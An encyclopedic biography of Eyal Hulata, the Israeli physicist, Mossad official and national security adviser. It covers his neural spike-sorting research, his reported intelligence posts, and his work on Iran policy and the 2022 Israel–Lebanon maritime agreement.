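# Eyal Hulata: from physics and the Mossad to Israel's National Security Council

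## Who is Eyal Hulata, and what did he study?

Eyal Hulata (born 1976) is an Israeli physicist and former intelligence official. From August 2021 to January 2023 he was Israel's national security adviser and headed its National Security Council (NSC), first under Prime Minister Naftali Bennett and then under Yair Lapid. Before that he worked for more than twenty years in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. The main dates are these:

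- Until about the start of 2021: the Mossad, in technology and later in strategic planning
- June 2011: doctorate in physics from Tel Aviv University
- February to July 2021: chief product officer of Pagaya, an Israeli financial-technology company
- 15 August 2021 to 8 January 2023: national security adviser and head of the NSC
- Since June 2023: senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank on security and foreign policy

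Sources differ slightly on when Hulata took office as national security adviser. The Wexner Foundation's *Bio of Dr Eyal Hulata* gives July 2021, the month of his appointment, while JNS's *Israeli Cabinet approves Eyal Hulata’s appointment as national security adviser* (2021) says he was to begin on 15 August. FDD (2023) announced him as the first senior fellow of a new programme for foreign experts. ICDS's *Eyal Hulata*, a speaker's page that the Estonian think tank updated in April 2026, still listed him at FDD.

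The NSC has less power than its name may suggest to an American reader. The government created it by resolution in March 1999, belatedly applying a lesson of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, to give the prime minister a staff that could bring together the views of the army, the intelligence agencies and the ministries. The Government Law of 2001 provides for such a staff, and since July 2008 the law has also defined the NSC's responsibilities, partly in response to the Second Lebanon War of 2006. NSC staff write assessments, prepare cabinet discussions, follow up on decisions and talk to their counterparts abroad, but the Security Cabinet, a committee of ministers, makes the decisions. The prime minister is free to ignore the NSC's recommendations, so a national security adviser's influence depends on the prime minister.

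Much of Hulata's later career has involved the dispute over the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. As adviser, Hulata coordinated Israel's national effort on Iran, and the think tank he then joined had long opposed the deal.

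### Degrees

Hulata earned a bachelor's degree in physics, or in mathematics and physics by some accounts, through Talpiot. In this programme, the Israeli military sends selected recruits to study science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and prepares them for technical leadership in defence.

Tel Aviv University's *טקס הענקת התואר* (2011), the Hebrew booklet for the degree ceremony of 15 June 2011, documents Hulata's doctorate. It lists each new doctor's earlier degrees, thesis subject and supervisor. Hulata's supervisor was Eshel Ben-Jacob, a physicist who worked on living systems. His entry also lists a master's degree from Tel Aviv, without a date, which his official biographies leave out. The journal received his first paper with Ben-Jacob in January 2000, eleven years before the doctorate, so some of the research described below may well belong to the master's.

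He has a second master's degree, in public administration (the Jerusalem Post has "public policy"), from the Harvard Kennedy School. He went there on the Wexner Israel Fellowship, which pays for Israeli public servants to spend a year at the school. None of his biographies dates that year, but the Wexner Foundation's *Wexner Alumni in Israel Assume New Roles* (2021) puts him in Class 21. Class 27 finished in May 2016, according to the foundation's *Our Israeli Graduation at Harvard* (2016), and Class 29 began in the summer of 2017, according to its *Welcome to Class 29 of the Wexner Israel Fellowship*. Both dates fit a pattern of one class a year, which would put Class 21 at Harvard in 2009–10.

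When Bennett chose him in July 2021, The Jerusalem Post reported that he had served in the Mossad for 23 years. If so, he joined around 1998 and did all his published scientific research while working there.

### A thesis about living neurons

Hulata's doctoral thesis was about living nerve cells. Its subject, in translation, is "Study of the activity of networks of neurons in regularity-complexity space". His papers with Ben-Jacob use the same two terms, regularity and complexity, and are about living nerve cells in dishes. At least one online biography mistakenly links his doctorate to the artificial neural networks of machine learning, which the Hebrew phrase for "networks of neurons" can also mean.

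Physical Review Focus' *Unexpected Rhythms May Reveal How Nerves Connect* describes how the group's physicists grew these networks. They laid down a polymer that rat neurons need to grow, patterning it to produce narrow strips of about 50 cells, squares of 10,000 and circles of up to two million. The cells connected to each other and began to fire without a stimulus. Electrodes under them recorded the activity for days at a time.

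### The spike-sorting paper of 2000

A neuron fires by producing a short voltage pulse, or spike. An electrode outside the cells picks up spikes from several neurons at once, so neuroscientists have to work out which neuron produced each spike, a step called spike sorting, before they can study how the network behaves.

Researchers first sorted spikes by height, but two nearby neurons can produce spikes of the same height and different shape, according to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, a 2015 review. Researchers then tried matching each spike against a stored template for each neuron, which takes manual work and must be adjusted again whenever the shapes drift.

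*Detection and Sorting of Neural Spikes Using Wavelet Packets* (Hulata, Segev and colleagues, 2000), published in *Physical Review Letters*, listed three obstacles. Spikes from distant neurons are hard to distinguish from background noise. Spikes that arrive together combine into a shape that matches neither neuron's. A typical experiment also yields about 250,000 spikes, too many to sort by hand.

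Their method starts from the wavelet transform, which compares a signal with copies of one short wave, stretched to different lengths and slid along to different moments:

F(a, b) = ∫ f(t) · (1/√a) · ψ((t − b)/a) dt

Here f is the recorded voltage and ψ is the short wave, or mother wavelet. The number a sets how far to stretch the wavelet, and b sets where to place it. A large value of F means the signal has a feature of about that length at about that time. The method suits spikes because they are brief. A Fourier transform, by contrast, breaks a signal into waves that never end, so it blurs the timing.

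The wavelet transform can also be seen as a cascade of filters. The first splits the signal's frequency range into a low half and a high half. Each later filter splits the remaining low half again, so the bands get narrower towards zero frequency. These bands are the same for every signal, so the differences between two neurons' spikes may not fall neatly within them.

Wavelet packets split both halves at every level, which produces a full tree of bands. The analyst may pick any set of bands from the tree that covers the whole range without overlap. Three rounds of halving already allow 26 such covers, and a stretch of 256 samples, the length Hulata and colleagues used, has room for eight rounds and about 10⁴⁵ covers. That is too many to try one by one, but a program can work through the tree, comparing each band with its own two halves and keeping whichever scores better. The paper uses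 two scores for this comparison.

The first is Shannon's information function, which is entropy with the sign reversed:

M(q) = Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Each qᵢ can be read as the share of the signal's energy that falls on one coefficient in a band. With four coefficients and the energy spread evenly, each share is ¼ and M is −log 4, or about −1.39. If one coefficient holds all the energy, M is 0, its highest possible value. The score is therefore higher for a set of bands that represents a spike with a few large coefficients and leaves the rest near zero.

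That is a good way to describe a spike compactly. It is less good for sorting, because two neurons' spikes may both pack neatly into the same few numbers. For sorting, the team used a second score, which compares the energy shares q of one class of signals with the shares p of another:

D(q, p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The two sums combine into Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) log(qᵢ/pᵢ), in which no term can be negative. D is zero when the two classes distribute their energy identically, and it grows as the distributions become more different. With two coefficients, D is about 0.04 if one class splits its energy 60/40 and the other 50/50, and about 3.5 if the splits are 90/10 and 10/90. The score is high for bands in which the classes look different, regardless of how well those bands describe either class alone. Hulata and colleagues call it mutual information or cross entropy, but it is now usually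 called the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### How well it worked

The team tested the method on cells from the cortex of one-day-old rats, grown on an array of 60 electrodes, each 10 micrometres wide and 200 micrometres from the next. They recorded spontaneous activity for six hours at 12,000 samples a second per electrode. They chose one electrode that picked up several neurons with overlapping spikes. Whenever its voltage rose above 3.5 times the noise, they cut out a window of 256 samples, about 21 milliseconds.

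To find the right bands, the team sorted a few dozen windows by hand into four groups, three for different kinds of spike and one for noise. For each of the six pairs of groups, they used the second score to choose the set of bands that best distinguished the two. The six sets were largely the same. From the combined set, the team kept the nine coefficients that best separated the groups, then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to do the rest of the sorting.

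The team compared the method with principal component analysis, which was the usual tool for the job and still is. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the recorded waveforms vary most and describes each spike by its position along them. The team assembled 400 events by hand for the test, 100 of each spike type and 100 of passing noise.

| | Type 1 found | Type 2 found | Type 3 (largest) found | Noise taken for spikes |
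|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet packets | 88% | 93% | 95% | 10% |
| Principal components | no separation | no separation | 95% | no separation |

Using wavelet packets, the team found 276 of the 300 spikes and mistook 10 of the 100 noise events for spikes. The two methods tied on the largest spikes. Wavelet packets did better only on the two weaker types, which principal components grouped with the noise. Those are the ones that matter, since any method can easily find a tall spike.

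These percentages come from a single electrode, which the team picked because it showed the problem the method was meant to solve. Hulata and colleagues state that the same coefficients worked on other electrodes and in other experiments, but they give no figures for them. The team also judged the correct answers by eye, with no independent recording from inside a cell to confirm which neuron had fired, so the percentages measure agreement with a human sorter. It is also unclear from the article whether the few dozen windows used to choose the bands were among the 400 in the test.

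The comparison was also uneven, because the wavelet method used nine dimensions and principal component analysis used two. The team chose two because, in their data, only the first two principal components captured a larger share of the spikes' energy than of the noise's. Those two held 76% of the spike energy, compared with 74% for the nine wavelet packets. By that reasoning, a third component would mostly have added noise, but the team reports no run with three or four. They also used labelled examples to select the packets, while principal component analysis uses no labels, so some of the gap between the methods may come from the labels rather than from wavelets.

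A longer paper, *A method for spike sorting and detection based on wavelet packets*, followed in May 2002. It extended the tests to electrodes that picked up as many as five neurons and added a comparison with the ordinary wavelet transform, which wavelet packets also outperformed. It has 166 citations in Scopus, a respectable number for a methods paper in this field.

Wavelets did catch on in spike sorting, though in a different form. *Unsupervised spike detection and sorting with wavelets and superparamagnetic clustering* (2004) returned to the plain transform and combined it with a clustering method that needs no hand-sorted examples. Wave_Clus, the software built on it, was the most popular spike-sorting package by 2016, according to *Processing and Analysis of Multichannel Extracellular Neuronal Signals*. Automation was probably a large part of its appeal, since a laboratory with 60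 electrodes does not want to label a few dozen windows for each.

Principal components also remained in use, and were still the benchmark in *A Framework for the Comparative Assessment of Neuronal Spike Sorting Algorithms* (2016). *Strategies for High-Performance Resource-Efficient Compression of Neural Spike Recordings* (2014) reports that they hold up well against wavelets, especially where the wavelet basis fits the data badly. Hulata's choice of bands was meant to prevent a bad fit, so this counts less against his version of the wavelet method than against the plain one. *Spike sorting based on shape, phase, and distribution features, and K-TOPS clustering* (2018) gives the fairest assessment. It says that some studies favour wavelet features over principal components, but that the result does not carry over to every set of recordings. The 2000 paper is one of the studies that favour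 wavelets, and its result comes from one electrode.

### Regularity and complexity

Ben-Jacob's group sorted spikes to find out whether a network of neurons left to itself fires in an organised way. In *Long Term Behavior of Lithographically Prepared In Vitro Neuronal Networks*, Segev, Benveniste and colleagues (2002) studied the bursts of about a tenth of a second in which the cells tend to fire together. Hulata was the third of eight authors. The group measured the intervals between bursts and how much each interval differed from the next. Existing models predicted a bell curve, but in networks of every size the group found a Lévy distribution, in which large jumps are much more common. Ben-Jacob told Physical Review Focus that this "actually proves" a built-in hierarchy in the networks. That is too strong, because a hierarchy is only one explanation of the long tail they observed, and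 quite different processes can also produce long tails.

Hulata's next two papers as first author tried to quantify the organisation of the networks' activity. Hulata, Baruchi and colleagues (2004), in *Self-regulated complexity in cultured neuronal networks*, applied the method from the spike-sorting work to recordings of a whole network. They covered a chart of time against frequency with rectangular tiles, choosing the tile shapes that extract the most information about the sequence. Activity counts as regular if the tiles look much the same everywhere, and as complex if they vary both locally and across the whole chart. When the team shuffled a recording, putting the same events in random order, its complexity fell to the level of sequences they had constructed artificially, which shows that the complexity they measured lies in the order of events. Hulata, Volman and Ben-Jacob (2005)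 pursued the subject in *Self-regulated Complexity in Neural Networks*, published in the journal *Natural Computing*, starting from the fact that the cultures show patterns on several time scales at once, from synchronised spikes to bursts and bursts of bursts.

Both titles use "self-regulated" to express the idea that living networks, unlike non-living systems, control their own complexity by internal means. In *Structural Complexity of Biotic Dynamics*, Ben Jacob presents this as a suggestion that would have testable consequences "if correct", and concedes that complexity has no agreed definition. A recording that loses structure when shuffled is certainly not random, but the shuffling test can't show whether the cells are regulating anything.

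Other members of the group applied the two measures to new material. *Contextual regularity and complexity of neuronal activity*, by Ayali, Fuchs and colleagues, applied them to insect neurons, and Hulata was one of its eight authors. He was also one of five authors on a 2007 paper, *Coemergence of regularity and complexity during neural network development*, which followed loose cells as they wired themselves into a network. At first the single neurons fired with high regularity and low complexity. Regularity dropped during the wiring, and then both rose together once the cells were firing as a group. The "regularity-complexity space" of the thesis title is presumably a chart with one measure on each axis, on which a growing network traces a path. The artificial networks in the 2007 paper are simulations of the cultures. The group built them to see whether wiring cells into clusters would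 raise complexity in a model as well, and found that it did.

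## What did he do in the Mossad, and how much of it is public?

The Israeli government has confirmed that Hulata headed two divisions of the Mossad, one for technology and one for strategic planning and policy. The journalist Yossi Melman has reported that he was also deputy head of operations, and an online biography lists one more post without citing a source. The dates of these posts are not public, and neither is much about his work in them.

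### The two confirmed posts

The prime minister's office named the two divisions on 11 July 2021, when it announced his appointment as national security adviser. JNS's *Bennett taps former Mossad official as national security adviser*, The Jerusalem Post, and Kahana and Shoval's *PM Bennett names new national security adviser* (2021) all drew on that statement when they reported the divisions, so they count as one source. It is a good source, because the Mossad reports directly to the prime minister, whose office was well placed to get the job titles right.

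Kahana and Shoval write "Strategic and Political Planning Department", while JNS writes "Strategic Planning and Policy Division". The Hebrew words for "policy" and "political" share a root, so these are probably two translations of the same division's name.

The statement also briefly described his duties. According to The Jerusalem Post, it said he had worked to advance diplomatic relations essential to Israel's security and had developed technology for the Mossad's needs "in a broad range of fields". The Algemeiner's *Israeli Cabinet Confirms Ex-Mossad Officer Eyal Hulata as National Security Adviser* (2021) describes the same duties as part of his new job. That must be a mistake, since the NSC coordinates policy and does not build equipment for the Mossad.

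The diplomatic work presumably belonged to the planning division. Secret diplomacy is one of the Mossad's regular tasks, and DW reported that Yossi Cohen, who headed the agency until June 2021, travelled widely in the Arab world. The names of the governments Hulata dealt with are not public. According to the Wexner Foundation's biography, he formed and led the division, and this was his last post in the Mossad. The prime minister's office called him only the division's head. Hulata presumably supplied the biography, and nothing contradicts it, but "formed" could mean creating a new division or merging existing offices.

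The same biography calls his other division "Operational Technology". This may be the full name of the Technology Division or a narrower unit inside it. Ynetnews gives some idea of the ground such a division covers, in an account of the reorganisation that Cohen's successor, David Barnea, began in June 2021. Barnea split the Mossad's Technology Directorate into three divisions:

- a cyber division
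- a digital division, which handles cloud computing, artificial intelligence and the penetration of data repositories
- a division that develops and manufactures equipment for operations

The equipment division sounds closest to "operational technology", but Hulata had left the Mossad months earlier, and it is unclear how the directorate divided its work in his time. Because he had already left, he was not one of the four division heads who resigned over Barnea's changes.

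At least one technical problem the Mossad faced during Hulata's years there is public. In January 2010 the Mossad sent more than 20 operatives to Dubai to kill Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, who helped smuggle weapons and money from Iran to Hamas. They killed him, but the Dubai police then used biometric technology and cross-checked data to expose the operatives' assumed identities. After that, according to Ynetnews, Israeli operatives could no longer simply change identities and move on. The Mossad's technologists must have worked on this problem, but there is no public record of whether Hulata did.

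### Operations, and a doubtful fourth post

Melman reported in Haaretz in July 2021 that Hulata had been deputy chief of the Mossad's operations department. He served directly under Cohen, who then headed the department and was also deputy chief of the Mossad. Israel National News, the English site of Arutz Sheva, summarised the article.

This is weaker evidence than an official statement, but still fairly good. Melman has covered Israeli intelligence for decades and quoted former Mossad officials and senior army officers who had worked with Hulata. They also called him a "genius", so they were not neutral, but that doesn't make them unreliable about which job he held. The prime minister's office left the post out, but this matters little. JNS reported the two divisions as part of "a series of senior administrative positions", so the official list was never meant to be complete.

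Melman also called Hulata an expert in the tactical use of technology by the Mossad, the air force and Military Intelligence, and wrote that Hulata had met his American counterparts many times.

The fourth post, head of a team on unconventional weapons (nuclear, chemical and biological), appears in an online biography with no citation. The prime minister's office did not mention it, and it is also missing from the biographies published by Hulata's later employers and hosts. The claim needs a source, but it is plausible, because a physicist would be a natural choice for such a team and the Mossad has spent more than 25 years trying to delay Iran's nuclear programme.

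### Dates and length of service

According to The Times of Israel's *Ministers approve new national security adviser*, Cohen was national security adviser from 2013 to 2015. He had been deputy chief of the Mossad before that, so Hulata's time under him in operations should have ended by 2013.

Reichman University's *Dr. Eyal Hulata* credits him with a decade in senior executive roles, in almost the same words as the Wexner biography. Counted back from the start of 2021, that decade began around 2011, the year of his doctorate and probably soon after his year at Harvard. The planning division came last, and he most likely worked in operations before technology. But no source gives a year for either, and he could have run the technology division first.

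Most of the published figures for his total service in the Mossad are compatible. The prime minister's office and The Jewish People's Podcast both gave 23 years, and the biographies from Wexner, Reichman, FDD and ICDS all give "more than 20". Only the online biography differs, giving 17 years in the Mossad after his military service.

Military service would explain the difference almost exactly. Hulata turned 18 in 1994. Talpiot recruits study for about three years and then usually must serve around six more. If he spent those six years in the Mossad, he arrived there around 1998 and finished his military service around 2004, and another 17 years would bring him to 2021. The online biography uses the word "continued", which implies that he was already at the Mossad as a soldier. No official source confirms this, but it is very probably right because the dates fit so well. The 23 years would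 then also include his year at Harvard.

### The Israel Defense Prize

Hulata won the Israel Defense Prize for work in the Mossad. The president of Israel has presented it since 1958, usually three or four times a year, to people and organisations that have contributed significantly to the country's defence. English sources also call it the Israel Security Prize or the Israeli Defense Award, because the Hebrew word *bitachon* means both "security" and "defence".

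The prime minister's office mentioned the prize, as do most of his biographies, but they don't give the year or the project. The Wexner Foundation's biography is the most specific, and it says only that the award was for achievements during his intelligence career. It is also not public whether he won it alone or as part of a team.

Work that wins this prize is often kept secret, though not always. The public usually learns about as much as is in the headline of Israel Hayom's *4 classified projects awarded Israel Defense Prize*, published on 6 July 2021, five days before Hulata's appointment was announced. *2023 Israel Defense Prizes Announced*, from Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives little more detail, describing one of that year's winners as a joint technological initiative of the Mossad and Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit.

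The government occasionally names an operation. *4 security projects awarded this year's Israel Defense Prize*, an article from the American group Christians United for Israel, reports that one year's winners included the Mossad personnel behind the theft of Iran's nuclear archive from Tehran in early 2018. Hulata was in the Mossad at the time, but nothing public connects him to the operation.

### What he thought of the nuclear agreement in 2015

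On 13 July 2021, two days after Hulata's appointment was announced, the Hebrew news site Zman Israel reported that in 2015 he had thought it wrong to oppose the nuclear agreement with Iran and had wanted Israel to try to influence the terms instead. Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, opposed the agreement outright.

Netanyahu based his case against the Iran agreement on the size of the danger. Freilich writes in *The Experts Assess the Iran Agreement of 2015* that Netanyahu called it a bad deal that threatened Israel's future and repeatedly compared the moment to 1938, the year of the Munich agreement with Hitler. On that view, somewhat better terms are not worth much if the deal still leaves the country's existence at risk, and stopping it justifies a quarrel with an ally. Netanyahu made much the same point in 2021 at a ceremony for Barnea, where, in remarks quoted by Crisis Group,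 he said that if Israel had to choose between friction with the United States and removing an existential threat, removing the threat would prevail.

The argument for trying to influence the terms starts from Israel's weak position as a country outside the talks. According to RAND, an American research institute, Israeli leaders proposed conditions that many Western analysts thought unfeasible, such as dismantling nearly all of Iran's civilian nuclear infrastructure. Some Israeli analysts doubted that the country could have any influence without more flexible positions. Negotiators have little reason to accommodate a government that will reject any deal they can realistically get.

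In *A Good Deal for Israel*, Chuck Freilich (2015), a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, argued that the agreement was good for Israel despite its flaws because it gave Israel time to deal with nearer threats such as Hamas and Hezbollah. He thought the agreement's critics had no feasible alternative, and he expected Netanyahu's course either to fail or to seriously endanger the relationship with the United States.

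Two former heads of the Mossad held related views. Meir Dagan supported the agreement, according to The Jewish Press (2022). He believed that Iran's leaders were rational and that the economic benefits would draw the country into the global community. He also thought Netanyahu was making a big mistake by fighting the White House so openly. Ynetnews quoted Ephraim Halevy as calling public opposition to the negotiations "the wrong kind of strategy". He wanted a deep, quiet dialogue with Washington.

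Hulata's reported view is narrower than Dagan's or Freilich's. A person can dislike an agreement and still think that fighting it in public wastes influence. On that view, the disagreement with Netanyahu was largely about whether Israel could stop the deal. In 2015 it could not, and the agreement went ahead over Netanyahu's objections. This supports the view attributed to Hulata, although nobody can show that a quieter approach would have won better terms. Netanyahu's defenders can answer that the United States left the agreement three years later.

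This was a minority view, but Hulata would not have been alone in holding it. RAND's *Israel's Iran Policies After the Nuclear Deal* (2016) found that the overwhelming majority of Israel's political and security leaders were highly sceptical of the agreement, although some in the security community saw value in rolling back Iran's programme for a number of years. The argument continued long afterwards. Barnea believed the agreement had brought Iran closer to a bomb, and Ynetnews reports that he clashed over it with Aharon Haliva, then head of Military Intelligence.

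The claim about Hulata comes from a single press report, published six years after the event, and he does not appear to have commented on it. It is unclear which post he held in 2015 and whether advising on the agreement was part of his job. If the online biography is right about that team, his work on unconventional weapons would explain why anyone asked him.

### Pagaya and climate technology

Hulata's first job after the Mossad was at Pagaya, for a few months in 2021. Pagaya described its business that year as using machine learning to analyse risk, mainly in consumer credit and real assets. It connects banks and online lenders with institutional investors, and uses models to find loans and other assets that those investors would want to hold. The company had 275 employees in New York and Tel Aviv and hoped to reach 300 by mid-year.

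His biographies from Wexner and FDD give his title as chief product officer, while the online biography has "chief process officer". Someone may have expanded the abbreviation CPO wrongly. "Product" is better supported, since it appears in the biographies that most likely came from Hulata himself. What he worked on there is not public.

During the same months he took his "first steps" in climate technology, according to the Wexner Foundation's biography, which does not name a company or project.

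## What did he do as national security adviser?

Naftali Bennett became prime minister in June 2021 and named Hulata his national security adviser on 11 July. The cabinet approved the choice on 19 July, and Hulata took over on 15 August from Meir Ben-Shabbat, who had held the post under Netanyahu. He stayed for almost seventeen months. His publicly known work mostly concerned Iran, a maritime border with Lebanon, an attempt to end the war in Ukraine, and technology cooperation with the United States.

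### Why Bennett chose him

Bennett called Hulata "a very creative, very experienced person", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cabinet approves Mossad's Dr. Eyal Hulata as national security advisor*, and the prime minister's office cited his understanding of Israel's strategic challenges. Melman gave more specific reasons for the choice in Haaretz, as summarised by Israel National News. He thought Bennett wanted someone visibly non-partisan, and also a technologist, because modern intelligence depends on technology. His third reason was that Hulata already knew the American agencies. Those contacts probably proved the most important, since the United States was involved in nearly everything Hulata worked on.

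### Iran: preparing for a strike

Hulata has said that most of his work in the Mossad was on Iran, and Bennett put him in charge of the national effort against its nuclear programme. In *The Israeli Perspective* (2025), an FDD podcast episode, he said he set up interagency forums, made sure the agencies shared intelligence and got more resources, and brought them together every few weeks to check their progress against agreed goals.

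Lapid, a guest on the same episode, said that he and Bennett found "a gap between the talk and the walk" when they took office. Netanyahu had talked for years about stopping Iran, but military preparation lagged behind. Hulata agreed, saying that Israel should have prepared in the years after the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and that the military had not made Iran a high priority. He added that this had not surprised him, because he had left the Mossad only seven months earlier.

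Lapid, Netanyahu's political rival, first called it "quite a significant gap" but soon afterwards said it "was not that wide". Hulata is the better witness because he had seen the preparations from inside under Netanyahu, but he had then been responsible for fixing the problem he described. Neither man gave details, which are secret. They were the only guests, so listeners heard no answer from Netanyahu's side.

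One of Lapid's stories suggests that he and Netanyahu agreed on what Israel needed. After losing the November 2022 election, Lapid called Netanyahu about a military project and offered to fund it if Netanyahu promised to keep paying for it. Lapid described this as one of the few things they did together "in a positive way". Hulata counted the funding among the Lapid government's last important decisions on Iran.

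### Iran: the argument with Washington

Hulata's main channel to the Americans was the Strategic Consultative Group, which he led jointly with Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser. It brought together senior defence, intelligence and foreign policy officials from both countries. The group was already meeting before Hulata joined; The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Discuss Iran in First Meeting of Strategic Group* describes an earlier video meeting between Sullivan and Ben-Shabbat. It first met in person at the White House on 5 October 2021, according to JNS's *US national security advisor tells Israeli counterpart Biden still committed to diplomacy*. Hulata and Sullivan met again in Jerusalem on 22 December, as Daily Alert noted, and in Washington on 31 May 2022.

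Both governments said after these meetings that Iran must never get a nuclear weapon, but they disagreed about how to prevent it. The Americans wanted to try diplomacy first. In October, an American official told reporters there were "other avenues to pursue" if it failed but would not say what they were, Al-Monitor (2021) reported. By May, the officials were also discussing economic steps and reviewing cooperation between the two militaries, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Meeting of the U.S.-Israel Strategic Consultative Group* (2022).

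Biden wanted to return to the 2015 agreement and then negotiate a "longer, stronger, broader" one. The new agreement would last longer, do more to prevent work on an actual weapon, and cover missiles and Iran's support for armed groups. Hulata told the FDD podcast that he had made two arguments against this plan.

The first was that a return to the agreement in 2022 would have gained only a few years, after which Israel would face a richer Iran. Some of the agreement's limits were due to end from 2025, and by 2031 Iran could have a nuclear industry of any size without sanctions.

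His second argument was that the United States would have to use up its leverage, both pressure and offers of sanctions relief, on getting Iran back into the old agreement. Once Iran had the relief, it would have no reason to make further concessions. "You are never going to get two concessions from Iran," he said. By Hulata's account, Iran did demand a promise that no second negotiation would follow, which supports his prediction.

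Hulata and his prime ministers made their case in private. They told Biden they would not speak against him in Congress, as Netanyahu had done to President Obama in 2015. Hulata had reportedly favoured a similar approach at the time. Lapid said he had refused American requests more often than Netanyahu had, but "behind closed doors".

In the summer of 2022 Biden told Lapid that he would not accept Iran's terms. According to Hulata, Iran also wanted the United States to stop listing its Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation and international inspectors to close their investigations into its past weapons work. Hulata spent an "immense" number of hours on the subject with his American counterpart, but it is hard to say how much Israel contributed to the outcome, because Biden might well have refused these terms anyway.

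A supporter of the agreement could accept both of Hulata's arguments and still prefer a few years of limits to none. Israel had argued against returning to the deal but had no agreed replacement for it. Hulata himself said that Iran kept advancing after the talks failed, and asked what the American "plan B" was.

### The Jerusalem Declaration

Biden visited Israel in July 2022, two weeks after Lapid replaced Bennett as prime minister. Hulata had been preparing the visit with the Americans since Bennett was in office, and the Israelis wanted Biden to put his commitments in writing. On 14 July Biden and Lapid signed the Jerusalem Declaration, in which the United States pledged never to let Iran acquire a nuclear weapon and stated that it was "prepared to use all elements of its national power to ensure that outcome" (Berman, 2022, *Document contains MOU security assistance commitments*).

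Hulata said that he would have liked the strongest possible wording and that it was up to the Americans to decide what "all elements" meant. This left the main disagreement unresolved. Crisis Group recorded that during the visit Lapid argued that only a credible military threat would stop Iran, while Biden still thought diplomacy was the best way.

He also attached great weight to a sentence in the declaration about Israel's ability to defend itself by itself. He took it to mean that Biden had accepted in writing that Israel could attack Iran whether or not this suited American interests. That reads a lot into the phrase. In October 2024, after an Iranian missile attack, Biden pressed Israel not to strike Iran's nuclear and oil facilities, so he evidently did not think the declaration had settled the matter.

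### The maritime border with Lebanon

Israel and Lebanon have formally been at war since 1948 and had never agreed on a border at sea. They disputed about 330 square miles of the Mediterranean that might contain gas. American mediators had been trying to settle the matter for a decade, and negotiators had worked with four possible lines, which Makovsky (2022), in *Israel Debates the Lebanon Maritime Deal*, explains:

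| Line | Whose position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Israel's, registered with the UN in 2011 | Israel gets the whole disputed area |
| Hof line | A compromise by the American mediator Frederic Hof | Lebanon gets 55% |
| Line 23 | Lebanon's, before and after its larger claim | Lebanon gets the whole disputed area |
| Line 29 | Lebanon's from late 2020, never filed with the UN | Lebanon's claim grows to 550 square miles |

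The October 2022 agreement follows Line 23 in the open sea. Close to the shore, it leaves things as they were, including a line of buoys that Israel had laid about three miles out to sea for security. The border there will stay undecided until the two countries agree on a land border.

The gas terms are more complicated, because a possible field called Qana lies on both sides of the new line. The text in UN Peacemaker's *Maritime Border Deal Agreed between Israel and Lebanon* (2024) lets the holder of Lebanon's licence, then the French firm Total, develop the entire field for Lebanon. Israel gives up its right to drill there, and Total pays Israel for its share of the field, which Lapid put at 17%. Lebanon is not a party to the payment, so its government can say it pays Israel nothing.

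Lapid said that the agreement would give Israelis "billions". The Israeli Energy Ministry estimated that the Qana field might yield about $3 billion in profit, and 17% of that is roughly $500 million, if the field holds any gas. The total reaches billions only if it includes other gas, such as that from Karish, an Israeli field outside the disputed area that Lapid's government had insisted was not part of the negotiations.

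#### Who negotiated it

Udi Adiri, a former director-general of the Energy Ministry, led Israel's team until the prime minister's office took over the talks. He resigned days before the American envoy, Amos Hochstein, made his final proposal. The Jerusalem Post cited reports that Adiri opposed the emerging agreement and was frustrated by how Hulata conducted the talks. Adiri wrote that he had left for a holiday and a new job, and that the agreement was "fully consistent with the professional position" given to ministers. His account contradicts the report that he opposed the terms, but does not address his reported frustration with Hulata.

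Hulata announced on 11 October that "all our demands were met", according to Israel Hayom's *Final maritime deal proposal may lead to historic agreement* (2022). The cabinet gave the deal its first approval the next day, and Israel and Lebanon completed it later that month at a UN base on the border. Axios' *Israel and Lebanon finalize historic U.S.-mediated maritime deal* (2022) describes how the delegations entered a tent from opposite sides and each gave Hochstein its signed copy.

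#### Did Israel surrender?

Three weeks before an election, Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, called the agreement a "historic surrender" to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia and party. In Ynet's *Netanyahu calls Lebanon deal 'historic surrender'*, Lapid's party replied that Netanyahu had been an enthusiastic supporter and objected only because he had failed to get an agreement himself. But Netanyahu's own negotiations had been based on Line 1 and the Hof line, both much better for Israel than Line 23.

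Hulata answered that Lebanon "did not get 100% of what it asked for". Whether that is right depends on whether Lebanon's claim is taken to be Line 29 or Line 23. Lebanon gave up a good deal compared with Line 29, but it got Line 23 in the open sea and had to accept only the buoys and a payment to Israel from Qana. Hulata had better arguments about what Israel received in return. He told reporters in a briefing covered by Israel National News that Lebanon had recognised a border with Israel and declared that it had no further maritime claims, and that Israel could now produce gas with less risk of attack.

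Netanyahu also said that the government had given in to threats. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had threatened Karish, and Makovsky notes that Israel held off extracting gas there in the weeks before the deal. The delay is some evidence for the charge, although a government close to an agreement has other reasons to avoid a clash.

Another objection was that Hezbollah would spend the gas money on missiles. Hulata replied that the threat of American sanctions had for years kept Hezbollah from getting Lebanese state income, and that a stronger Lebanese state would depend less on Hezbollah. The Jerusalem Post (2022) reported that Israel expected the United States to guarantee this in a letter. At his briefing, hours after ministers had voted, Hulata conceded that the two sides were still drafting the letter.

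The legal dispute concerned a small strip of territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from a state's coast. A state is sovereign in these waters but has only economic rights in the zone beyond them. An Israeli law of 2014 requires a referendum, or the votes of 80 of the 120 members of parliament, before the government can give up sovereign territory. Hulata acknowledged that Israel was conceding territorial waters, though less than 10 square kilometres of them, according to a separate report by Israel National News. The attorney general decided that the law did not apply. She recommended a parliamentary vote but did not require one, and the cabinet chose not to hold it. Interior Minister Ayelet Shaked voted against the agreement according to The Jerusalem Post, but Eichner's *Lapid says maritime border deal reduces risk of war with Hezbollah* reports that she abstained.

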